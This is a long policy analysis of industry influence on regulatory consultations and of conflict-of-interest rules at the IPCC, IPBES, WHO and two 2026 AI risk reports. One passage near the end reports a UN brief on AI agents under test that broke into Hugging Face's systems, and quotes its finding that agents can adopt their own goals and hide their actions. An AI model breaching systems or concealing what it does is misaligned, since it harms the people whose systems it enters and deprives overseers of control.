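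In 2014 the European Union revised its Tobacco Products Directive, which regulates how tobacco is made, packaged and sold. In *Quantifying the influence of the tobacco industry on EU governance*, Costa, Gilmore and colleagues (2014) analysed the drafts with Wordscores, a word-counting program later used on WHO's sugar guideline. They set eight tobacco industry texts at 0 and five texts from health groups at 1, so a lower score means wording closer to the industry's. The European Commission's 2010 consultation paper scored 0.52, its 2012 proposal 0.45 and the final law 0.40.

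The shift towards the industry was statistically significant, but the three documents are of different kinds. The program scored about 2,600 words of the consultation paper and 12,000 of the final law. Words beginning with "econom" made up 0.25% of the final law, compared with 0.14% of the tobacco companies' own texts. That is probably due less to lobbying than to the directive's legal basis, the EU's power to regulate its internal market.

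The changes in policy are better evidence. The Commission dropped plain packaging and limits on shop displays before it published its proposal. The European Parliament and the member states then cut the size of picture warnings from 75% to 65% of the pack and rejected a ban on slim cigarettes, and a ban on menthol cigarettes was delayed by five years. The industry had lobbied hard for all of these changes. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that the health department may have started from a strong public health position, in which case the text could only move toward the industry's position.

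The Commission's consultation on the directive drew more than 85,000 submissions, many of them duplicates. The researchers analysed 20 selected documents, so they could not tell whether the duplicates had any effect. The duplicates may have contributed to the delays, which were an aim of a leaked Philip Morris plan, but the industry was also lobbying individual politicians and mobilising retailers at the time.

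### Do mass campaigns work?

Campaign groups and companies often ask their supporters to send an agency the same letter. *Lost in the Flood?*, by Balla, Beck and colleagues, counts each set of identical or nearly identical letters as one mass comment campaign. It compares 1,049 campaigns on 22 EPA rules proposed and completed between 2012 and January 2017 with 417 ordinary comments from companies and organisations. The average campaign had 8,083 letters and the median 285.

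In its published responses, the EPA mentioned the average campaign three times and the average organisation's comment 14 times. The researchers also checked whether up to five features of each rule, including its deadlines and reporting duties, had become stricter or more lenient, and whether each change matched what the commenter wanted. If a company asked for a later deadline and lighter reporting but got only the later deadline, its comment would score 0.5. Organisations' comments averaged 0.42 and campaigns 0.26.

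Larger campaigns did no better than smaller ones. The number of letters had a correlation of 0.01 with both the score and the number of mentions.

The gap between campaigns and other comments is harder to interpret because the two came largely from opposing sides. Regulated businesses and other regulated bodies sent 81% of the organisations' comments, while groups that wanted stricter rules ran 68% of the campaigns. When Balla and colleagues controlled for the commenter's side, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Business campaigns scored 0.39, compared with 0.16 for campaigns by groups that wanted stricter rules. The EPA may therefore have been more receptive to businesses than to their opponents, whatever form their comments took.

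In *Policy Influence*, Devin Judge-Lord objects to comparing form letters with technical comments because the same organisation often sends both. The Sierra Club's lawyers, for example, write a long submission while its online team collects signatures, and the letters may help the lawyers' arguments. He therefore grouped organisations into coalitions and checked whether each coalition got what it wanted. He found little evidence that public campaigns directly made coalitions more successful. Coalitions did better when they got more members of Congress involved, and campaigns brought in legislators, but legislators tended to side with business-led coalitions.

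One exception came in 2014, when the Federal Communications Commission proposed letting internet providers sell faster access to companies willing to pay, then changed its plan after many people wrote to oppose it. Who should get fast internet is partly a question of values, so public opinion is relevant. The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, argues that agencies should not dismiss a comment because a campaign supplied the wording, since companies also pay professionals to draft theirs. The Regulatory Review's *Mass Comments' Opportunity Costs* (2021) replies, in effect, that counting comments is a poor way to measure opinion, and that 50,000 identical letters usually add no more than one.

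### Number, information or fear of the courts?

Industry could owe its success to the number of its comments, to the information in them, or to the agency's fear of a lawsuit.

The campaign results are strong evidence that the number of comments alone does not matter, because identical letters add to the count without adding information. Judge-Lord cites several studies in which larger coalitions had more success, so the number of separate organisations may still matter.

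The evidence that comments inform regulators is mixed. In a survey of 115 former EPA regulators, cited in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), respondents valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations. Tran and colleagues analysed 2,664 substantial comments on 40 US government proposals and requests for information about AI. For comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other commenters. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and more law.

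Tran and colleagues conclude that comments alone give little support to Wagner's idea of information capture. But they counted citations, which would miss a company's unpublished measurements, and agencies often cannot get those elsewhere. They also left out reports that commenters attached as supplements, which may contain much of the technical detail. They did not study whether the agencies changed anything in response to the comments.

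Agencies plausibly fear the courts because a judge can overturn a rule if the agency ignored a significant comment. Each well-argued objection is therefore a legal risk. Removing a requirement is legally safer than adding one, because an agency that adds a major requirement may have to invite comments again. The Regulatory Review's *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms* attributes much of industry's advantage to this system.

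Lawsuits that reach judgment are uncommon, however. Wagner reports in *Revisiting the Impact of Judicial Review on Agency Rulemakings* that courts reviewed only 8% of the 90 air pollution rules. Another study found that few comments on financial rules included a threat to sue. This evidence does not rule out fear of the courts as an explanation, because agency lawyers can see the risk without a threat. In Love's study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, agencies made no related change to the binding text in about two-thirds of the cases where they cited a comment. Love argues that agencies cite comments partly to build a record they can defend in court. Fear of the courts may therefore lead agencies to answer a company's comment carefully more often than to change the rule.

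None of these studies compares the same comment with and without the possibility of a lawsuit. Wagner's study of 90 rules can't separate the three explanations, because the companies that sent the most comments probably also had the best data and the most lawyers.

### The EU's code of practice for AI models

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. The Commission appointed 13 independent experts to draft a code of practice that model providers could follow to comply with the Act. Work began in September 2024 in four groups. The experts wrote three drafts, on which nearly 1,000 people and organisations from industry, civil society and universities could comment. The Commission published the final code on 10 July 2025, about two months late.

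Model providers had more access than other participants, including separate workshops with the experts who led the drafting. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) reported in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission also gave a few leading American companies privileged access near the end of the process. It made practical sense to hear from providers, since they know how they test their models and would have to apply the code.

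Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, investigated the process using interviews and lobbying papers. Euronews (2025) reports that they concluded technology companies had "enjoyed structural advantages" and weakened the rules. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". The US government also wrote to the Commission to object to the code.

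The third draft did become more lenient in one important way. The second draft required providers of the most powerful models to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination, while the third listed it as a risk for them to consider. The final code requires these providers to always address four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model. Companies had wanted a shorter list, but so had some safety researchers, who thought the code should concentrate on the most severe dangers. We therefore cannot tell from the change whose request the experts accepted.

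In June 2025 the two groups complained to the European Ombudswoman that the European Commission had not responded to their concerns about conflicts of interest, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025). The Commission says that independent experts prepared the code in a process open to many stakeholders (*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*).

The number of comments probably mattered little here. Only a handful of companies took part alongside hundreds of other participants, but the code is voluntary and would have achieved little if they had refused to sign. That gave them leverage that no civil society group had. They still did not get everything they wanted, and Meta refused to sign the final version.

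### The American AI Action Plan

In February 2025 the White House asked the public what a national AI plan should include, and it received 10,068 responses by the March deadline. About 93% came from individuals, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank that used AI to sort the recommendations. The other 750 or so came from companies, universities and other organisations.

The White House published the plan in July. Some of the requests that companies made can be compared with it:

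| Request | Who made it | The plan |
|---|---|---|
| Support open-source AI | Companies and research bodies | Encourages open models |
| Speed up permits for data centres and power | OpenAI, Anthropic and others | Included, with an executive order |
| Promote exports of American AI | OpenAI and others | Included, with an executive order |
| Test powerful models for national security risks | Anthropic | Gives the task to a centre in the Commerce Department |
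| Override state AI laws | OpenAI and Google | Tells agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding funds |
| Allow training on copyrighted works | OpenAI and Google | Does not address it |

Washington Technology's *National AI Action plan should expand open-source offerings, respondents say* (2025) describes the first request. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists the executive orders.

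Companies got much of what they asked for, but this is weak evidence that their comments had influence. President Trump had already ordered officials to remove barriers to American leadership in AI, and the request for comments asked how to keep burdensome requirements from slowing private innovation. Companies that read the request could propose what the government already intended to do. The same companies were also meeting officials. Unlike the EPA, the White House did not publish answers to the comments, so nobody can check how it judged them.

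### What carries over to scientific reports?

The finding about identical letters probably applies to the IPCC too. Its authors are under even less pressure than American officials to treat comments as votes, because they assess evidence and do not choose a policy. Reviewers must also register, which makes a campaign of 8,000 letters impractical.

The correlation between industry comments and weaker rules is a poorer guide to how comments affect scientific reports. If fear of the courts explains part of industry's success with the EPA, comments on these reports should have less effect. IPCC authors also have no legal reason to prefer deletions to additions. But a company with a good reason for its request is no worse off when courts aren't involved, and published information should matter at least as much to authors whose job is to judge evidence as it does to regulators.

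Early contact seems likely to matter for scientific reports too, since its importance doesn't depend on American law. The EPA logged 178 contacts per rule before the proposal, more than four times the number of comments afterwards. The equivalent stage for a scientific report is the work on its scope and author list.

The new methods would be easier to use on IPCC reports than on American rules. Fan and Yao needed language models to work out which obligation each comment addressed, whereas IPCC reviewers give the page and line. A researcher could compare sentences with many comments, few comments and none within the same chapter, and record whether each became more or less cautious between drafts. It would be important to include the sentences with no comments, because they would show how much the authors revised without them.

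## Whom do conflict-of-interest rules cover?

The IPCC and IPBES require the people who write and oversee their reports to declare their interests, but they do not require this of reviewers. The IPCC records each reviewer's name and institution, but a researcher who compared IPCC sentences with and without comments could not learn from its files who had paid the commenters. WHO also requires declarations from many outside reviewers, and its nutrition department has asked for them from people who answer public consultations.

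| | IPCC | IPBES | WHO guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who declares | Leaders, lead authors, review editors, support staff | The same groups, plus members of task forces and expert groups | Panel members, evidence reviewers and other outside experts |
| Who reads the forms | Leaders of the working group, with a committee for difficult cases | One committee of nine | WHO staff, with advice from the ethics office |
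| What the public sees | Only the exceptions | No individual details | A summary in the guideline |
| If a conflict remains | Exclusion, with rare exceptions | Exclusion | Exclusion from some or all of the work |
| Expert reviewers | Not covered | Not covered | Covered unless they represent an organisation |
| Public consultation | Not covered | Not covered | Covered in some nutrition consultations |

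### What IPCC authors have to declare

Governments adopted the IPCC's conflict-of-interest policy in May 2011, after the InterAcademy Council's review. The IPCC (2011) decision quotes the council's list of people to cover, which runs from senior leaders to technical staff. The policy still follows that list closely, so it leaves out both expert reviewers and the contributing authors who supply text or data when lead authors ask for it. An oil company's geologist could therefore write a paragraph for a chapter without filling in a disclosure form.

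Candidates for the covered roles complete the form before they start. They state whether a company with an interest in the subject pays them, funds their research or covers their travel, and whether they own relevant shares or patents. The scientists elected to lead the working group then decide whether there is a conflict. They can refer difficult cases to a committee of the IPCC's elected leaders and two legal experts from its parent UN agencies.

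An author can resolve a conflict, for example by selling shares or staying out of the relevant discussions. Otherwise the IPCC excludes the author, unless the committee decides that the author offers something unique and that the IPCC can manage the conflict. In that case the IPCC has to publish the conflict and its reasons for making the exception. All other disclosure forms are confidential, and the IPCC destroys them five years after the assessment cycle ends.

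The policy describes a conflict of interest in two ways, so it is unclear how it applies to company employees. One paragraph covers any current interest that could significantly impair a person's objectivity or give an organisation an unfair advantage. Under the next, a conflict exists where someone could "secure a direct and material gain" from the report. An oil company employee writing about carbon capture could easily meet the broader description, since the employer might benefit, but it is much harder to say whether the employee would gain personally.

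The IPCC let employees of Aramco and Chevron work on its most recent report on cutting emissions. If it followed its rules, it found no conflict, agreed on a way to resolve one, or published an exception. Outsiders can check only whether it published an exception.

The policy covers only current interests, so someone who left a coal company last year would usually not have to declare that job. The group that drafted the policy for the IPCC (2011) looked at the rules other international organisations use for salaried staff and considered them unsuitable for volunteer scientists, because such rules might discourage them from taking part. This is a reasonable concern for a body that relies on hundreds of unpaid authors, but it doesn't explain why the completed forms have to stay secret.

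### One committee at IPBES

IPBES's *Conflict of interest policy and implementation procedures* copies much of the IPCC's wording, including the limit to current interests, but a single committee reads every author's form. Three of its members come from the IPBES Bureau, five represent the UN regions, and one is a legal expert. Governments nominate the regional members, and IPBES (2023) called for such nominations in November 2023.

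If the committee finds a conflict that an author cannot resolve, the author has to leave, even if they have unique expertise, but they can ask the Bureau to review the decision. The forms are confidential here too. If IPBES followed its policy for the business assessment, the committee decided that the authors from BP, Tata Steel and the other companies either had no conflict or could resolve it. The committee may have had good reasons, but readers cannot see them.

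The critics of the pollinator assessment therefore got only part of what they wanted. The policy requires authors with industry funding to declare it, but the committee decides whether they can hold leading roles.

Any reviewer can comment on an IPBES draft without declaring any interests. The IPBES conflict-of-interest policy mentions reviewers only in its discussion of bias, which it defines as a strongly held view that brings no personal gain. It recommends managing bias by choosing reviewers with a balance of perspectives, which is difficult when reviewers choose themselves.

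### WHO's more detailed rules

WHO's rules may be more specific because its guidelines can recommend one company's product over another's. Its guidance for experts counts interests from the previous four years as current, so a recent job with a drug company still matters. The WHO handbook sets a reporting threshold of $5,000 for investments, but acknowledges that the figure is arbitrary and that much smaller rewards can influence people.

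The WHO officials who run a guideline review the experts' declaration-of-interest forms and can ask WHO's ethics office for advice. Leaving this review to them is a weakness, because they also help choose the experts and have a guideline to finish. IPBES's conflict-of-interest committee is further removed from the work.

WHO is more open about the results. Before a guideline group starts work, WHO may publish the proposed members' names and invite objections, as it did for its group on ultra-processed foods. In its *Public notice and comment* for that group, WHO promises to report relevant interests, and any steps taken, in the guideline. The forms stay confidential, but the Guidelines Review Committee will not approve a guideline that lacks a summary of them.

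WHO staff can decide that an interest needs no action beyond disclosure, keep the expert out of some discussions, or exclude the expert altogether. The handbook's list of interests that should always lead to exclusion includes owning more than $5,000 of shares in a company whose product the guideline considers and being married to someone who works for the manufacturer.

The handbook's examples are more lenient than its list. In one, an expert owns more than $5,000 of shares in the maker of an antiviral drug and is excluded only from the discussions and recommendations on antivirals. In another, an expert whose spouse works for a drug's manufacturer leaves the room while the group discusses that drug. Under the list, neither expert should have been in the group. Leaving the room also does little to prevent informal conversations or to reduce colleagues' reluctance to criticise a product that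 a fellow member has an interest in.

Under a separate rule, WHO doesn't accept funding for guidelines from companies, or from organisations that are not independent of them. The handbook also requires staff to confirm that funders receive no money from commercial entities. Read strictly, that requirement would rule out as a funder the pain association that helped pay for the withdrawn opioid documents while receiving money from opioid makers.

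### Why could sugar companies comment but not join the panel?

WHO's *Sugars intake for adults and children* (2015) states that company representatives are unsuitable for any WHO guideline group because of actual, potential or perceived conflicts of interest. Companies could still comment on the draft, and nearly a third of the comments came from industry.

The arrangement separates supplying information from making decisions. A sugar producer can point out a mistake in the draft, as the Canadian Sugar Institute did, without voting on the limit. If its representative sat on the panel, the other members would also find it harder to discuss the producer's motives.

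WHO now bars companies with an interest in a guideline from contributing to it, except where their information or opinions are essential, as when a manufacturer might hold the only safety data on a new drug. WHO must then give all interested companies the same opportunity to contribute, limit them to the part of the process where it needs them, and report their involvement. They can never attend the meeting that decides the final recommendations.

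Company representatives in this position do not fill in a declaration. WHO reasons that the form checks the independence of people who give independent advice, and nobody expects a company's spokesperson to be independent. Peer reviewers who represent an organisation are also exempt. The handbook suggests that a soft-drink industry representative might usefully review a guideline on sugar. Staff and the expert group should judge each comment on its validity, taking the reviewer's interests into account.

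This works when the affiliation reveals the interest, but a charity or professional society may depend on company money without its name showing it. WHO avoided this problem in its consultation on the sugars draft by requiring a declaration from everyone who commented. It said it wanted to understand their interests when assessing their comments. Ten years later, it applied the same requirement to individuals and organisations commenting on its draft guideline on nutrition labelling, according to IUNS (2024), the international union of nutrition societies.

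WHO's staff saw what commenters on the sugars draft declared, but the published list of commenters leaves this out. The list's categories don't reliably show who has industry ties. WHO put the two sugar bodies and the International Life Sciences Institute, which food and drink companies fund, under nongovernmental organisations. It also mistakenly listed an Italian association of dietitians under the private sector.

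### The framework for outside organisations, and the tobacco exception

Since 2016, WHO's Framework of Engagement with Non-State Actors has governed its dealings with companies, nongovernmental organisations, foundations and universities, but not with individual experts. WHO examines who funds and controls an organisation, and treats it as part of the private sector if it is not independent of companies. This rule would have helped to classify the pain societies in the opioid case and the industry-funded institute in the sugars consultation. The framework also requires WHO to publish, wherever possible, outside organisations' submissions to its consultations.

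WHO will consider working with companies in most industries, including food, though it promises particular caution with those whose activities harm health. It refuses to engage with tobacco and arms companies. In 2000, a WHO-appointed committee studying tobacco companies' internal documents reported that the companies had worked against WHO through organisations that appeared independent. Tobacco also kills many of the people who use it as intended, so WHO shares no health goal with the companies that sell it.

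Article 5.3 of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, a treaty adopted in 2003, requires governments to protect their tobacco-control policies from the tobacco industry's commercial and other vested interests. The treaty's guidelines advise officials to meet the industry only when necessary to regulate it, and to hold those meetings openly. They also advise governments not to accept the industry's help in drafting policy.

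Article 5.3 gives officials a legal reason to refuse private meetings with tobacco companies and treat their submissions with suspicion, but it doesn't prevent the companies from answering public consultations. Tobacco companies lobbied hard over the EU's 2014 directive even though the EU is a party to the treaty. No similar treaty covers sugar, alcohol or fossil fuels. Extending the approach to those industries would be harder to justify where companies hold information that assessors need, as energy companies do about carbon capture.

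WHO treats individuals who have worked for tobacco companies less strictly than the companies themselves. All experts must disclose such work, but it does not automatically disqualify them. Someone who worked in the industry long ago and now studies its methods could therefore still serve as an expert.

### Declarations that anyone can read

The European Medicines Agency, which evaluates medicines for the EU, publishes each expert's CV and declaration of interests on its website. Employees of drug companies cannot serve as experts. For other interests, the restrictions depend on the kind of interest and the expert's role, and are stricter for a chair than for an ordinary member. Committee minutes record who had to stay out of which discussion.

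Outsiders can therefore check whether the agency applied its rules, which they could not do with a confidential form. The UK's Scientific Advisory Committee on Nutrition does something similar on a smaller scale. Its members list relevant shareholdings in a register and state whether each is worth more than £5,000.

Publishing declarations of interest exposes people's finances to colleagues, journalists and opponents. Many of the agency's experts already work for national medicines regulators and are used to such rules. An unpaid IPCC author at a university might be less willing to accept them. A summary of each author's relevant employers and funders would reveal less about their private finances and still answer most of the critics' questions about company authors.

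The agency's experts file declarations of interest, but people who comment on its draft guidelines do not. The agency does publish many of those comments with the sender's name and its own response, so readers can see which company asked for what.

### Should commenters have to declare their interests?

The case for exempting commenters from conflict-of-interest rules is that a comment can be judged on its evidence. If the engineer from the cement association is right that the figure for concrete is out of date, it needs correcting whoever employs her. Authors decide what to change, so a commenter with a conflict has less power than an author with one. Busy authors might also dismiss a good point if the commenter had declared a conflict.

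Paperwork could deter the reviewers the IPCC most wants to attract, such as specialists in poorer countries who review in their spare time. It would also take staff about 228 hours, at ten minutes each, to assess declarations from the 1,365 people who commented on the first draft of the cities report.

Most of that work is avoidable, however. The IPCC has to assess an author's form because it may need to exclude the author. It could ask each reviewer to state in one line who is paying for the review, and pass the answer to the chapter team with the comments, without having to assess or exclude anyone.

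The argument for disclosure is strongest when authors cannot check everything. An author who reads three of the twenty papers that a reviewer cites trusts the reviewer to have described the other seventeen fairly. Knowing that a manufacturer had commissioned the comment would give the author a reason to read a few more.

Authors also need to know about sponsors to interpret a pattern of comments. Suppose a university scientist, a consultant, a farmers' group, a think tank and a retired official all ask the authors to change "reduces" to "may reduce". If the five had reached that view independently, the authors would have good reason to think the sentence was faulty. If one pesticide association had arranged all five comments, they would count for no more than one, and perhaps less, because an association with a product to protect may object to a sound sentence almost as readily as to a faulty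 one. The authors could not tell from any single comment that the five had been coordinated.

Disclosure would not catch a reviewer who lied, and a company could still ask its staff to comment as private individuals. But a false declaration is riskier than silence, because a journalist or a court case might expose it. Disclosure would also give researchers a better record than the affiliations they use now, which are a poor guide for the consultants and self-described independents on the IPCC's list.

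The sugars consultation shows that an organisation can ask every commenter for a declaration and still receive plenty of comments, including from industry, but it doesn't show how many people the form put off. Nobody seems to have studied whether WHO's staff gave a comment more or less weight after reading the sender's declaration. The WHO handbook acknowledges that little is known about how members of guideline groups treat information from colleagues with conflicts of interest.

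## How are AI risk reports reviewed, and what part do AI companies play?

Two international teams published scientific risk reports on AI in 2026, and AI companies contributed to both. Eighteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, reviewed a draft of the International AI Safety Report, which came out in February. Employees of Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce helped write the preliminary report that a UN panel released on 1 July. Outsiders can't trace the companies' influence, because neither team seems to have published any review comments, replies to them, or individual declarations of interest.

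### Two rounds for the International AI Safety Report

The series began after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, where world leaders asked for a shared assessment of the science. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner. The UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Quebec research institute that Bengio founded, supply the staff who run it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) cover what general-purpose AI systems can do, what risks they pose and how to manage those risks. Like IPCC authors, they do not recommend policies.

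More than 30 people, mainly from universities, think tanks and research groups, wrote the 2026 edition. None gave an AI developer as an employer, though two described themselves only as "Independent". The writers sent early drafts of the chapters to outside specialists, then sent a combined draft to an advisory panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, a group of senior researchers, and representatives of companies and civil society. The writers and the chair considered the feedback and used it "where appropriate".

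No government approves the text, and no reviewer can insist on a change. The authors may therefore reject a company's comment, just as IPCC authors may reject an expert's comment on a chapter. But Bengio and colleagues do not mention written answers to comments or review editors, both of which the IPCC uses.

### Who reviewed the draft

About two-thirds of the 18 companies develop their own large AI models. The others include the consultancy Deloitte and small firms such as Digital Umuganda in Rwanda. Thirty civil society bodies also reviewed the draft, so companies made up 38% of the 48 organisations. Their share of the comments could have been quite different, because some organisations may have sent many more comments than others.

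As in WHO's sugars consultation, the categories are unreliable. The civil society list includes NASSCOM, the trade association of India's technology industry. It also includes five organizations whose own people helped write the report, such as the Alan Turing Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI. Those five were less of an outside check than the list suggests. No company on the industry list had anyone on the writing team.

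No Chinese company reviewed the draft, although American and Chinese companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. China did nominate someone to the advisory panel, and two of the senior advisers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Leading American AI companies reviewed the draft, but the US government apparently did not, since Bengio and colleagues do not list the United States among the countries that nominated panel members.

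There seems to have been no open registration like the IPCC's, so a company could not have had dozens of employees register separately and send comments. The choice of whom to invite mattered more, and Bengio and colleagues do not explain how they made it.

They also thank about 70 "informal reviewers" by name but don't list their employers. One is James Manyika, who joined Google as a senior executive in 2022. Readers who don't recognise the names can't tell how many others work for AI companies. Government nominees can have company jobs too. Japan's nominee for an earlier edition was Hiroaki Kitano, a Sony executive, according to the UK government's list, *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety expert advisory panel members*.

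### What the published procedures require

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set out principles and procedures for the first edition. These were due for revision before any later edition, but no newer version seems to be public, so it is unclear which rules applied in 2026.

The 2024 procedures give the chair the final decision on the scope, the choice of writers and the wording. Members of the government-nominated panel comment on drafts. If they can't agree, the chair decides, and those who still differ can have their views recorded in a footnote or an appendix. The procedures do not mention company reviewers, who therefore have no right to have their dissent recorded. Recording it would have shown readers which findings a company disputed.

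The procedures' only principle on interests is that reports should be transparent about "the interests of those contributing to outputs". They provide no declaration form, assign nobody to assess conflicts, and set no rule for when an interest should exclude someone. The 2026 edition lists the writers' employers and the reviewing organisations, which is useful but incomplete, because a professor who consults for an AI company, or whose laboratory runs on its grants, is listed under a university.

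Another principle is that the process should be "open and publicly known". The procedures ask the secretariat to collate the advisory panel's comments, but they don't require anyone to publish the comments or responses to them.

This secrecy matters for decisions larger than the wording of a sentence. The 2025 edition also covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. For 2026 the team narrowed the scope, "following extensive consultation", to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise from the most advanced AI. AI companies facing copyright lawsuits had a reason to welcome the change. Bengio's stated reasons are that rigorous analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high and that the UN panel would cover the broader subjects. Safety researchers may have wanted the same thing as the companies, as with the shorter list of risks in the EU's code of practice. Publishing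 the record of the consultation could show who asked for the narrower scope.

Some questions about conflicts of interest concern the chair's own institutions. In May 2025 the British government announced a contract with Mila to find and recruit the experts who would deliver the report, according to its procurement site, Find a Tender (2025). Kahl (2026), in *One Expert, Many Seats*, reports that the government awarded the £720,000 contract without competition and cited Mila's relationship with Bengio as its first reason. The law required an assessment of conflicts of interest. A minister confirmed that officials had done one but did not agree to publish it.

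Kahl, a blogger, also describes a research programme at the UK AI Security Institute that has industry partners among its funders. Bengio sits on the programme's advisory board, and the programme granted up to £697,756 to LawZero, a non-profit he founded. The government says that the board has no role in choosing grants, but when asked in the House of Lords what interests the board's members had declared, it did not answer that part of the question. Kahl does not accuse Bengio of anything, and there was a practical case for the Mila contract, since the writers had to answer to the chair. None of this shows that a company influenced the report, but outsiders can learn little about how officials weigh such ties.

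### A UN panel with no plenary

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Under its *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. They produce one report a year, which may inform policy but not prescribe it, and shorter thematic briefs when they see a need. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. The Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 from more than 2,600 applicants, over an objection from the United States, Euronews reported. In March the members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs.

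In the IPCC and IPBES, a plenary of governments decides the rules on conflicts of interest, drafting and approval. The UN panel has no such body. Oweke, who negotiated for 134 developing countries, explains that governments couldn't agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague resolution, which left the co-chairs and vice-chairs to work out the rules of procedure. Developing countries wanted governments to give the panel some guidance, which richer countries opposed. Both sides broadly agreed that the panel needed protection from large technology companies.

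Governments can question the co-chairs at the General Assembly up to twice a year, but they do not review drafts or approve the text. Bengio defended this at a United Nations press briefing in July, arguing that mixing facts with preferences distorts the truth, as had happened to some extent in the wrangling over the IPCC's summary. The arrangement prevents companies from getting a friendly government to hold up a sentence, as an oil company might at the IPCC, but it also loses the ordinary government comments that catch mistakes.

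In June the panel's co-chairs described its process to the General Assembly (United Nations, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026). Members split into seven working groups, on subjects from the science of AI to child safety. Everyone could read the other groups' drafts and attend their meetings, the whole panel met weekly, and volunteers from each group formed an editorial team. The panel wrote the report in about a month and a half, Ressa later told journalists, whereas a single IPCC review round lasts eight weeks.

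Neither co-chair mentioned outside reviewers. Bengio told the Assembly that the panel might set up a way to consult experts and stakeholders beyond its own members, so the preliminary report probably went through internal review only. If so, neither the companies without a representative on the panel nor their critics had a formal opportunity to comment.

The panel's first thematic brief followed on 21 September and examined an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A United Nations press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), called the brief an "advance unedited version". Oweke had warned that these briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual report. There seems to be no public record of whether OpenAI or Hugging Face saw a draft. But the conclusions were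 unfavorable to the industry. The panel found that "basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked" and that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal their actions.

### Company staff among the members

Oweke counts four panel members whose primary posts are at big American technology companies, and adds that some of those companies face accusations of suppressing unfavourable research by their own employees. He does not name the members, but the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* page gives everyone's position. The first four people in this table appear to be the ones he means. The other four also have a current role in a company:

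| Member | Company role | Other post |
|---|---|---|
| Girmaw Abebe Tadesse | Leads Microsoft's AI for Good Lab in Kenya | |
| Joëlle Barral | Leads AI research and healthcare innovation at Google DeepMind | |
| Maximilian Nickel | Research director at Meta | |
| Silvio Savarese | Chief scientist of Salesforce | Professor at Stanford |
| Andrei Neznamov | Managing director at Sberbank, a Russian bank | Chairs Russia's AI ethics commission |
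| Román Orús | Co-founder and chief scientist of Multiverse Computing | Professor of physics |
| Awa Bousso Dramé | Chief executive of CoastGIS | |
| Tuka Alhanai | Founding partner of Ghamut, an AI services firm | Leads research at NYU Abu Dhabi |

These roles differ. Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta build the kind of models that the panel assesses, while CoastGIS advises governments. The table leaves out past jobs. For example, Jian Wang, who founded Alibaba's cloud business, has directed a Chinese research laboratory since 2023. A rule like the IPCC's, which covers only current interests, might not require Wang to declare the earlier work at Alibaba.

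Some of the concern about members involves governments as much as companies. When the Assembly appointed the members, Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert nominated by Russia, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The only Russian on the panel is Neznamov, whose employer is mostly state-owned.

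The panel could have limited the role of company staff more strictly. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) recommended a separate industry advisory council, so that developers could share what they know without deciding the report's conclusions. It also proposed a limit of three experts with industry ties in each working group, but the resolution set no such limit.

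Four members out of 40 can't outvote the rest, and a single member has no veto. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) presents its preliminary report as a "broad consensus" and does not expect anyone to endorse every point. Determined objections may still affect the findings, though. Ressa told the Assembly that 40 scientists who must agree "build toward the center", and that the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation. She called the result "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling." An AI company employee who sincerely doubted a finding about that company's products could therefore have helped to soften it, as could an academic who doubted it for reasons unrelated to industry. The preliminary report does not record who disagreed about what.

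### Declarations and donors

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI relies on disclosure to answer doubts about its independence. The resolution requires candidates to disclose all financial, professional and personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep doing so after appointment. Its *FAQ* adds that members serve in a personal capacity, that the UN secretariat does not direct their scientific work, and that the UN does not review or approve their findings. Kahl, who criticizes how Britain handles overlapping roles, praises the UN on this point. He reports that the declarations were assessed before nomination and that measures were agreed where necessary, including recusal from discussions.

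But the resolution does not require the panel to publish the declarations, so readers cannot see which members had to stay out of which parts of the work. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden made this their main criticism in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (2026), published a week after the report. They complain that the panel asks the public to trust its members because they are scientists, and they propose reforms that include published declarations and a standing committee on conflicts of interest.

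Tucker and colleagues are also concerned about money. The resolution lets companies, foundations and governments contribute, provided that the contributions are public. The panel names its donors as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose money comes from the technology industry. It does not give the amounts, any conditions attached, or the split between cash and help in kind. Tucker and colleagues say this is "not evidence of capture". The publisher of their article, Tech Policy Press, disclosed that it has also received grants from the Omidyar Network.

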